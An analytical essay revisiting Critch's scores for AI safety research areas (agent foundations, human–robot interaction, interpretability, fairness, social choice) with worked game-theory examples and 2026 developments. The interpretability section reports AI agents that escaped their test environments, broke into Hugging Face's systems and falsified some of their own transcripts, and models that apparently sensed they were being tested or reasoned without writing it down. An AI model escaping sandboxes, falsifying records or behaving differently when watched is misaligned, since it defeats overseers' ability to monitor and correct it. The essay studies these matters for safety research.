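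The arithmetic treats every operation as either perfectly safe or catastrophic, but most failures are less severe, and people can often recover from them. Suppose a failure must get past three independent safeguards to cause disaster, and each stops 90% of failures. One failure in 1,000 then gets through, so operations can fail about once in 1,670 times with the same 55% confidence of avoiding disaster. The tolerable failure rate is lower if the safeguards share a weakness, for instance because all three use the same language model. Recovery is also possible when harm accumulates, since a river can absorb far more waste over a century than in a week.

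Critch also lists very different events together. People have delegated far more than a million tasks to chatbots without causing human extinction, so the average risk of delegating one must already be very low. The risk from an AI system upgrading itself could be very different, so a single average for both would be of little use to a regulator.

The need for extreme reliability also does not show that society needs this particular theory. Commercial airlines have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights, and the industry got there largely by investigating crashes and changing its practices. It could do that because each crash left the rest of the industry able to learn from it. The case for agent foundations is stronger where the first serious failure might leave no one able to learn from it, but Critch does not say how a theorem would reduce the risk of any operation on his list.

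### Learning from theory

A 2026 seminar offers some evidence on whether studying these problems improves people's thinking. Thirty participants, mostly with scientific or technical training, spent a month on the theory of aligning superintelligence. The organisers discouraged experiments and anything on which participants could make real progress within the month. According to the organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8.

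Some participants worked in governance or public communication, or hoped to. The organisers at first considered their presence a flaw in a theory seminar, but these participants reported that the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about governance. Critch would have expected that, since he valued the area for preparing people to do other work. But the participants had chosen to spend a month on theory, and the organisers asked for their ratings soon afterwards, with no comparison group. The high ratings show that participants felt they had learned a lot, but not that they made better decisions about AI as a result.

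*AFFINE* also suggests why this kind of education may become more valuable. AI systems now do well at technical mathematics and other precisely stated problems. The organisers expect them to lag at deciding which questions to ask, and point out that it is hard to judge intellectual work you could not do yourself. If the organisers are right, researchers will need less skill at proving theorems about agents and more at noticing when a theorem rests on the wrong definition.

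### Agent foundations since 2020

Critch estimated in 2020 that MIRI, with a small staff, was making about half the world's progress in agent foundations. His reading list also drew on the groups of Vincent Conitzer at Duke and Joseph Halpern at Cornell. He scored the area's neglect at 8 and forecast 7 for 2030, because he did not expect academic work to grow much.

Critch did not foresee that MIRI would give up its agent foundations work. In June 2024, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic that it would get significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI had first considered giving the team a new focus or making it a separate group under MIRI's financial sponsorship.

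Critch's discussion of the area leaves out MIRI's reason for stopping. He worried about what people would do with the results, while Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that any would come soon enough to matter. Someone who shares their view should also lower the educational score, since a researcher who spends five years learning to think clearly has five fewer years to use that skill. The MIRI employee who commented on the fundraiser, giving a personal opinion, still thought the team had been a clear success and that many of its ideas had become foundational to how AI researchers discuss agency.

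The work has continued on a small scale. Demski had grants for 2025 and 2026, and four people worked with him on a research project in spring 2025. Iliad, which organises conferences on the mathematics of alignment, planned its third Agent Foundations conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. It expected more than 100 people at a broader ILIAD conference that August. Dellago has announced a new organisation, AIXI Labs, that will use the mathematics of idealised learners to study the risks of superintelligence.

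Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, lists 10 papers under agent foundations on the *Theory* page of its review for the year to November 2025. Critch defined the area more widely, and related work on self-modifying agents, how agents form concepts and the mathematics of learning adds another 20. By comparison, Arb roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting language models' outputs, mostly at the companies that make the models.

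Critch's forecast of slow progress therefore looks right, if anything slightly optimistic. AI systems that are good at mathematics could still speed up progress enough to make it wrong by 2030. They would help most if the field mainly lacks proofs, and much less if it lacks the right questions, as *AFFINE* argues it does.

### Why Critch wanted researchers to work with robots

Human–robot interaction is less abstract than agent foundations. One paper on Critch's reading list describes a self-driving car that plans its movements using a model of how a human driver will respond. At a simulated junction, the car backed up slightly so that the human would go first.

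Critch valued the lessons of human–robot interaction partly because robots are hard for people to follow. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds that change continuously, and someone taking a cup from it cannot track all 14. Critch expected AI technology to change the world in more ways than people can consciously grasp, leaving humanity as a whole with the same difficulty. He thought many AI researchers outside robotics were mostly blind to this. The field also gives researchers regular practice at thinking about actual human beings.

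The comparison works less well for outcomes, because the person taking the cup can see at once whether the robot has dropped it, whereas people in an automated economy may not notice the damage for years. Researchers also no longer need a robot to encounter this kind of complexity, since nobody who talks to a large language model can follow its billions of internal numbers.

Critch based human–robot interaction's helpfulness score of 6 on the hope that most AI researchers would move into the field. He thought this would make AI better for the world, simply because researchers would have to think more often about people's desires, values and vulnerabilities. He put the chance of such a shift at more than 1% if, say, 100 more researchers made it their goal, and thought it could happen within 20 to 30 years.

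This estimate is hard to use because Critch doesn't give the chance of a shift without those 100 researchers. If that chance was already 0.9%, they might add only 0.1 percentage points. He also imagined people who set out to change their profession, so someone who just publishes a good paper on robot arms may not change it at all.

The hope is also hard to reconcile with Critch's definition of helpfulness, which is based on the services that research leads to. By that measure, human–robot interaction looks much like preference learning, which he scored 1. At least four of the nine papers on his human–robot interaction reading list are about machines working out what a person wants. Anca Dragan, then a Berkeley roboticist, co-wrote seven of those nine and three of the six on his preference learning list. Companies that sell robots have the same reason to fund such work as companies that sell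 software. Most of the five-point gap between the two scores therefore depends on how the research affects the researchers, a benefit that Critch counts again under educational value.

His one reservation was that researchers could use the field's methods to deceive people and so weaken society's norms of honesty. He had seen research with that aim. He still recommended the field "pretty solidly" because he thought readers of the Alignment Forum were unlikely to do such work. That is reasonable advice for those readers, but elsewhere he scores an area by what everyone is likely to do with it. Deceptive uses are also hard to separate from harmless ones in practice. A self-driving car might use a model of a human driver to back up politely and get them to go first, and a sales robot could use the same kind of model to detect when a customer is too embarrassed to refuse.

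### Whether contact with people makes researchers careful

Critch offers no evidence that working with human subjects makes researchers more careful about society, and his own account of other fields gives reasons to doubt it. Studying people can teach someone how to influence them as easily as how to protect them. Advertisers and product designers, for example, study real people and know a lot about their desires and vulnerabilities, and Critch expected them to use preference learning to get more clicks.

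A robotics experiment also involves only the person in the room. A researcher may learn to notice when a user is frightened or confused without ever considering people who lose work because of the robot. Critch's main worry was harm to outsiders, so the lessons of human–robot interaction would have to carry over from individuals to whole societies, and he does not explain how they would.

Dragan's career fits his hope better. Arb Research lists her among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind, so at least one leading figure in human–robot interaction went on to work on the safety of the most capable AI systems. But she may have chosen to study people because she already cared about such questions. A proper test would follow similar researchers who entered different fields and compare what they later worked on or refused to build.

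### From robots to language models

The neglect scores for human–robot interaction in Critch's table are for researchers who want to "do the right thing" by joining a field he thought nearly everyone should join. He gave a second set of scores, each a point lower, for readers who want to help found a small field. Multiplying helpfulness by neglect for 2020 gives 24 with the first set and 18 with the second, which puts human–robot interaction below side-effect minimisation and level with fairness.

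Critch thought commercial incentives might eventually support the shift, perhaps over the same 20 to 30 years. In one sense, they did so within two years. ChatGPT made conversation with ordinary people the main use of the most advanced AI systems, and this can count as human–robot interaction because Critch's definition does not require a physical robot. Many more AI researchers now work on systems whose sole purpose is to interact with people.

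However, they often have little contact with those people. An engineer who trains a model on human feedback may see thousands of recorded choices and never watch anyone use the product. Some researchers are trying to reduce even that contact by having AI systems generate the critiques and preferences used to train other AI systems, which Arb Research describes as a way to get round the "bottleneck of human feedback". Such methods may produce better models, but they remove the contact with real people that Critch was counting on. Other researchers on Arb Research's list do work closer to what he had in mind. They are trying to collect better human judgements, or to model how an assistant should learn what its user wants when the assistant can see only part of the situation.

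His forecast of 3 for 2030 therefore looks plausible for the technology for dealing with users, but too optimistic for the change in researchers' habits, which was why he wanted the shift.

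## Interpretability: 8 out of 10

Critch scored interpretability 8 for helpfulness and 6 for educational value. His case for it depends much more on the results of the research than his case for human–robot interaction, which he valued partly for its effect on the people who study it.

### Transparent, explainable and interpretable systems

Many researchers use these three words interchangeably. Critch thought that a useful distinction between them often runs as follows:

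- A system is *transparent* if users or developers can easily observe and track the important parameters of its internal state.
- It is *explainable* if people can produce useful explanations of its reasoning after the fact.
- It is *interpretable* if its reasoning already has a structure that people can follow, so that they need no extra engineering to explain it accurately.

Critch named Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, as the main advocate of this narrower meaning of "interpretable". Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will have a stroke. A neural network might do this with millions of multiplications, and engineers would then need a second program to suggest which facts about a patient had mattered. In a 2015 paper on Critch's reading list, Rudin and her colleagues instead had a computer learn a short list of if–then rules. The list itself makes the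 prediction, so a doctor can see how it was made by reading the rules from top to bottom.

Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, since one that always matched the original model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Another paper on Critch's list describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training pictures. The network does about as well as similar opaque ones. Critch's score for educational value reflects surprises like this, because they change how much openness society can expect of institutions that depend on AI.

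A large language model is much harder to interpret than a list of rules, because its developers can print every number inside it but mostly don't know which ones matter. Most of the recent research on these models produces explanations after the fact, so in Critch's terms it makes them more explainable, although the researchers call their work interpretability. Rudin's objection therefore applies to this research, and its explanations may be persuasive but wrong.

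### What Critch hoped to gain

Critch hoped interpretability would help developers avoid mistakes and let outsiders object before a system did harm. For example, before a trading program breaks a market rule, an inspector might find that it treats the rule as an obstacle to get around.

He thought cooperation between rivals might matter most because he feared institutions using a lot of AI would become opaque to one another. For example, two navies might promise that their unmanned ships will never fire first. Neither could confirm the other's promise by watching its ships, because a ship designed to strike first would behave peacefully until it struck.

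### How detection makes cooperation pay

Critch supported this hope with theoretical work on what happens when players can partly see each other's intentions. Game theorists usually assume that a player can switch plans without affecting what anyone else does. Halpern and Pass (2013) dropped that assumption in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. A *translucent* player believes that others may notice a change of plan and respond by changing their own.

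In Halpern and Pass's opening example, two companies each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. If the decisions stay secret, each company gains by suing whatever the other does. But each has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion might leak. Suppose a company puts the chance of a leak at ε and expects the other to sue if it finds out. Suing then brings r but adds an expected penalty of pε, so the company holds back if pε is greater than r. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, a leak probability just above 5% is enough to deter it. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might even benefit from spying on each other.

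The same reasoning applies to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Say that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. One player plans to defect, and the other detects the plan in time with probability a and answers by defecting too. The planned defection is then worth

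5(1 − a) + 1 × a = 5 − 4a

Cooperation is worth 3. The two are equal when a reaches one half, and cooperation pays better above that.

This assumes that the other player will certainly cooperate unless provoked. If the first player thinks the probability of this is only q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q(1 − a). Detection then has to be more likely for cooperating to be worth more than defecting, as the table shows.

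| Chance that the other player cooperates unless provoked | Detection probability at which cooperation pays |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 33% | 100% |

A player who thinks there is less than a one-third chance that the other will cooperate will defect even if detection is certain. Better inspection alone would therefore do little to make two states cooperate if each expects the other to cheat.

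Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, derived a simpler condition for a version of the game in which cooperating means paying a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Cooperation pays if and only if

αβb > c

where α is the probability of detection and β is the probability that the other player would otherwise cooperate. The left-hand side is the benefit that a defector expects to lose by getting caught. If the benefit is ten times the cost and β is 80%, α needs to exceed only 12.5%.

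Capraro and Halpern wanted to explain why people cooperate in anonymous laboratory games, where nobody can see anyone else's intentions. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where a guilty look may give them away. In their model, only the player's beliefs about detection matter. A state's secret ability to catch cheats would therefore deter nobody, and both sides of a treaty would have to trust the method of inspection.

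Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment in which 90% of people defected when they already knew the other player's choice, compared with 63% when they did not. Their model predicts this pattern, because a player who has already chosen cannot change that choice in response to a betrayal. Similarly, if inspectors discover a secret weapon only after its owner has used it, the other side cannot respond in time.

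Larger groups can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on the game. Suppose each player can pay a dollar into a common fund, and every dollar returns 40 cents to each player. In a group of three, a player who expects the others to contribute will contribute only if each of them has more than a 75% chance of noticing a failure to pay. In a group of ten, a chance of about 17% is enough, because more people may notice and withhold their own money. A treaty with many members could benefit in the same way, provided its members would respond to a violation.

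The other group game can end in a cartel like the one between the two shops' pricing agents. Two firms sell the same product, for which customers will pay up to 100. If both charge 100, they split the market and earn 50 each. A firm that secretly drops its price to 99 takes all the sales, unless its rival finds out and cuts its own price to the minimum. Keeping the price at 100 becomes more profitable than undercutting once the chance of detection reaches about one half. Capraro and Halpern count keeping the price at 100 as cooperation. Transparency between AI companies could help them collude in the same way unless regulators and the public can see inside the companies too.

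### Programs that read each other's source code

Critch's own contribution, published in 2019, concerns computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so one extra space in the opponent's code is enough to make it defect. Critch studied a more flexible design:

1. The program reads its opponent's code.
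2. It searches, up to a fixed length, for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it.
3. It cooperates if it finds a proof, and otherwise defects.

Critch proved that if the length limit is high enough, two such programs will both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The programs need not be identical. His argument adapts Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic about statements that follow from their own provability, to reasoners with limited computing power. A program that always defects cannot exploit this design, because there is no valid proof that it will cooperate.

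Halpern and Pass point out that earlier work on programs of this kind assumes that everyone knows everyone else's program. Their model requires only a chance that plans leak, which is closer to the situation of real institutions.

### From games to a company's neural network

An inspector at an AI company has a harder job than the players in any of these models. In Critch's model, a player's source code determines what it will do, and a short enough proof can establish this. A language model's weights also determine its outputs, but there are billions of them, and nobody can prove much about how the model will behave in a new situation. A company's conduct also depends on its managers, whose plans are not in the network. They could give inspectors access to a harmless model while running a different one elsewhere.

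The models of translucent players also leave out false alarms. Suppose that an inspection wrongly flags a cooperating player with probability f, and that the other player responds by defecting. With the payoffs used above, cooperation is then worth 3(1 − f), so the chance of detecting a real defection must be at least 0.5 + 0.75f for cooperation to be worth as much as defection. If f is 20%, inspectors must catch at least 65% of defections. A method that flags cooperating and defecting players equally often can never make cooperation the better choice.

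False alarms are a problem for interpretability. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found activity in the fish's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Meloux and colleagues argue that several popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, state their uncertainty, and test them against explicit alternatives.

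### Reading a model's activations

Researchers in 2026 can nevertheless read more from large models than they could when Critch scored the field. As a language model processes a text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers called *activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn them into English:

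1. One copy of the model receives the activations and writes a description of them.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to recreate the original numbers.
3. Engineers train both copies together to make the recreated numbers as accurate as possible.

A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the method reached 0.6–0.8. It scored 0.3–0.4 before this joint training, when the two copies had learned only from summaries of text.

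A false description can still allow accurate reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the readings in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a hungry animal. The reading at the end of the first line suggested that the model already planned to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, converted it back into numbers and used these to alter the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

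The readings have helped developers understand their systems. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The readings suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a separate test, AI agents with such readings were better than agents without them at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, and they could succeed without seeing its training data.

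A more important use for safety is finding out whether a model thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where Opus 4.6 appeared to believe this without saying so. They could not check the model's beliefs directly, but the readings showed suspicion more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. Results such as the later Claude models' perfect scores on a blackmail evaluation are less reassuring if the models thought they were being tested.

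The method also produces false claims. When a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a reading might mention a king who does not appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in readings from several neighbouring points in the text. That is reliable enough for an engineer looking for ideas to test, but a government deciding whether a rival has broken a treaty would need much better evidence.

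Other tools, such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens, give simpler readings. The lens identifies concepts represented in a model's middle layers by calculating how small changes in the model's activations affect its later processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that sorts activations into groups and discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary results, this version is more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, such as "France" when someone asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris.

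### Whether networks are legible already

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues, more radically, that researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that neural networks cram unrelated concepts into the same neurons when short of space. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers held this belief for years, so they trained a second model to untangle the first and studied the second model instead. When Cammarata and others first studied the image model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them. Later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

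Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, large models may be much closer to Rudin's standard than their critics supposed, because people could study the network itself without building a separate explanation. Engineers adopted the design changes to help networks learn, so this would also be a good example of making networks more legible without making them perform worse. But Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and people could understand each neuron without understanding what billions of them do together.

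testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a sympathetic response on LessWrong, describes some of the supporting evidence. In one language model, Goodfire could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations and increase the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The same response regrets that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on their unpublished designs. Those are the models that a treaty or a regulator would most want to cover.

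### A change of priorities

Meanwhile, the largest teams have shifted their focus from full understanding toward immediate uses. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses safety-relevant tasks with measurable results. One of his examples was work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, where adjusting the activations along one direction worked better than more complicated methods.

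Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better.

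Lindsey also gives reasons why the field seems more necessary now than in 2020. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will need to read activations to learn things they can now learn from text. Anthropic already runs activation-based monitors in its products, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

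The change makes sense for Critch's first aim, helping developers avoid mistakes. It may help less with agreements between rivals. A company can follow up an unreliable reading with more tests, but a treaty requires a method that a suspicious government will accept as proof. Such a method may depend on the slower research that both teams have cut back.

### Outside investigators and rival states

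An incident at OpenAI shows how far outsiders are from using these tools. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity test there escaped their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examined the published reports. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

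The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because the agents had looked into ways of editing or deleting them, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of those it assessed. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability", and Henry concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody looked inside the model. He attributes this partly to immature tools, but OpenAI was also not running its current system for monitoring written reasoning at the time. OpenAI says that system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Better science would not have helped investigators who had no access to the model.

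There appears to be no public case of a company or state using interpretability to verify an agreement with a rival. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical verification methods were not yet feasible. They thought greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, adds that researchers had proposed many mechanisms but had not worked out how to combine them without creating new weaknesses.

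Critch's argument is weakened by the possibility of physical inspection. States could agree to limit the computing power they use for training, and inspectors could count chips and measure electricity without interpreting any AI system. But they could not learn from this whether a navy's ships would fire first. Interpretability matters most for promises about what an AI system will do, which are also the hardest to check.

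The best current methods would be awkward for rival states to use on each other's models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves of their translator from copies of the model it reads. A rival state would need the model's weights to run the translator on its own, and the owner has good reason to keep those secret. If the rival used a translator supplied by the owner, it would have to trust that the owner hadn't tampered with it. A neutral inspector could train one on the owner's premises, but that again requires the physical access that Scher and Thiergart recommend.

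Interpretability's potential therefore seems to justify Critch's score of 8, but its results so far seem to merit a lower one. The evidence is strongest for its use by developers to understand their own models. Critch gave preference learning a 1, and his argument that it helps companies release products sooner also applies to this use of interpretability. Most of the difference between the two scores must therefore come from interpretability's use by outsiders and between rivals, for which there is much less evidence.

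### Commercial work and the neglect forecast

Critch warned that he might lose enthusiasm if commercial aims took over the field, and so far they have not. Companies now do much of the leading research, and some of it improves their products, as with the answers in Russian. But Lindsey and Nanda both justify their teams' choices mainly by safety, and Goodfire publishes basic research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released their code and translators for popular open models.

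The companies that build the most capable models now also decide who may look inside them and which findings to publish. Even research done purely for the public good can therefore leave the public dependent on a company's account of its own product. Critch wanted outsiders to be able to hold developers to account, so this should worry him more than whether a laboratory also profits from the work.

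Critch forecast that interpretability's neglect score would fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030 because he expected companies to invest in it to speed up product development. They did invest, but they also built and sold far more capable models without understanding most of what goes on inside them. The commercial pressure has been weaker than he expected, and concern about safety has motivated much of the investment.

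If neglect had fallen steadily, its score would be about 3.6 at the end of 2026. That seems roughly right for tools that help developers investigate their own models. It is too low for reliable monitoring, which Lindsey says the field has not achieved, and far too low for verification between rivals, where there has been little visible progress since 2020. A score of 4 or 5 for 2030 therefore looks more likely than 2. At 5, helpfulness multiplied by neglect would be 40 instead of 16, and interpretability would tie with accountability for first place in his 2030 forecasts.

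## Fairness and computational social choice: 6 and 7 out of 10

Interpretability can help people check whether an AI system follows a rule, but somebody still has to decide the rule when people want different things. Researchers in fairness and computational social choice both work on that problem. Critch gave fairness 6 for helpfulness and 5 for educational value, and social choice 7 for both.

### A risk score that cannot be fair in every way

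COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why both claims were true.

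A rating's *precision* is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend. Its *miss rate* is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. If a fraction p of the group reoffends (the base rate), then

False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the precision is 80% and the miss rate is 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in the other.

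| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating, even though nobody designed the score to be prejudiced. In the Florida records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With a score that was equally precise and had equal miss rates for both groups, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

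Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their three conditions were that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of reoffending in each group (calibration), that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and can approximately meet them only if one of those is close to true. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that a calibrated score can equalise one kind of error between groups, such as the miss rate, but that this is no better than replacing some of an existing system's predictions at random.

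Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when a calibrated score can give both groups equal error rates at one shared cut-off, and did this for COMPAS. By Chouldechova's formula, however, the inequality then shifts from error rates to the precision of a high-risk rating, which must differ between the groups.

Someone therefore has to choose which inequality to accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap in error rates remains at every cut-off. It suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A doctor who reads the score directly needs it to be calibrated. These choices are judgements about how much each mistake harms the person it happens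 to, and they can't be derived from a theorem.

### Four hopes for fairness research

Critch put the papers by Kleinberg and Pleiss on his reading list because they deal with social values that are hard to write down. He hoped that fairness research would reduce existential risk in four ways:

- Researchers would practise asking how to encode a value that serves society as a whole and that most people can accept.
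- They would notice the society around their inventions and feel more responsible for it.
- They would become more sensitive to unfair uses of power. Critch thought it unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving all of humanity a say, and he hoped this thought would discourage companies from releasing powerful systems too early.
- Their methods would meet governance demands and so make AI easier to regulate.

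The first two hopes, and much of the third, concern how the work affects researchers, as does his case for human–robot interaction. The third is the most directly connected to extinction, but the field's usual methods do not measure what Critch had in mind. They compare how a system treats different groups, and a system that killed everyone would treat all groups alike. His argument depends on a broader idea of fairness, in which people have a right to take part in decisions that endanger them.

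Researchers had yet to agree on the best definition of fairness, but Critch thought it mattered far more that technical people were thinking about it at all. He added that "when things are more fair, people fight less". The impossibility results make this less certain. If people can criticise almost any risk score as biased by some reasonable standard, more attention to fairness may give them more to fight about. That attention could also calm some disputes, since ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing partly about a conflict between definitions that neither had created.

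### From voting cycles to algorithms

Social choice theorists study how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The classic difficulty, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, can arise with only three voters.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's are consistent, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can pick the winner. If the group votes on A against B first, A wins but then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A against C, the final winner is B.

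In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule for three or more options must make one voter a dictator if it meets three conditions. The conditions are that the rule turns any set of rankings into one consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options based only on how people rank those two. Designers usually give up the last condition, which leaves them with many rules that can give different results from the same votes.

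*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second: C gets 25, B 24, A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out; A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
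| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a cycle, so the rule ignores the narrowest, A's 12–11 win over B | B |

Computational social choice adds the practical problems of running such rules on computers. Its researchers study how few questions a system can ask people and still find a good outcome, how to handle far more options than anyone could rank, and how hard it is to gain by lying. For example, three people might rate a chatbot's answer at 3, 6 and 6. If the system uses the average, the first person can lower the result from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they want, by reporting 0. If it uses the median, the result is 6 whether or not they lie. Critch also includes mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result.

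### A forecast in five steps

Critch thought society would need this research to write what he called the *algorithmic social contract*, meaning whatever broadly acceptable principles people expect algorithms to obey in their dealings with society. In 2018 he considered writing an article on its importance, but found that the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan had already made the point. Critch's case for the field is a forecast:

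1. Companies learn to build transformative AI that they can align with an individual customer, and they sell it. Sales bring in money and information, while hoarding looks antisocial and annoys political leaders.
2. The technology therefore spreads widely, in what Critch calls the "alignment revolution".
3. Society becomes too complicated to follow, unless people work very hard to keep it simple. They lose track of important international developments and can no longer hold the economy to account for keeping them happy and alive.
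4. Events move too fast for human monitors, so society needs algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. People could in principle agree to slow down instead, but Critch doubted that existing legal norms could keep such an economy stable.
5. Those norms are still much better than the replacements that many computer scientists naively propose. Critch therefore wanted money and influence to flow to the computer scientists who best understand how hard it is to codify social values, and he found most of them in and around computational social choice.

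This research might help in the case of the 1,000 factories that share a river. Their AI systems could cut emissions to a safe level in seconds, but the owners and the people downstream would first have to accept a rule for dividing the cuts.

Critch was least sure of the second step, and he welcomed research on what to do if a few owners kept the technology to themselves. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in the comments that much depends on how steeply AI's abilities rise with investment. If they rise so steeply that one system dominates, that system must either be democratic by design or have very secure controls on who can use it. If there are many powerful systems, though still far fewer than people, she thought it might be enough to make them good at cooperating. On her account, methods for combining everyone's preferences inside one system matter most if a single system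 dominates, which Critch thought less likely.

Critch called it a "terrible idea" to leave these questions to future AI systems, because people would then be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable. For example, an AI system could truthfully tell the 23 voters that a respected voting rule selects C. People who didn't know the other two rules wouldn't notice how much the result depended on the choice of rule.

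### Christiano's case for existing institutions

Christiano doubted that an aligned world would need much of this. He wrote that if researchers can align a system with one person, they can use the same techniques to align one with an organisation. People already know how to form firms and governments, and those bodies will use AI. Systems that represent individuals can also deal with each other in markets and democracies, as people do now. He agreed that many important problems would remain, but he wanted to know which of the biggest risks technical research could reduce.

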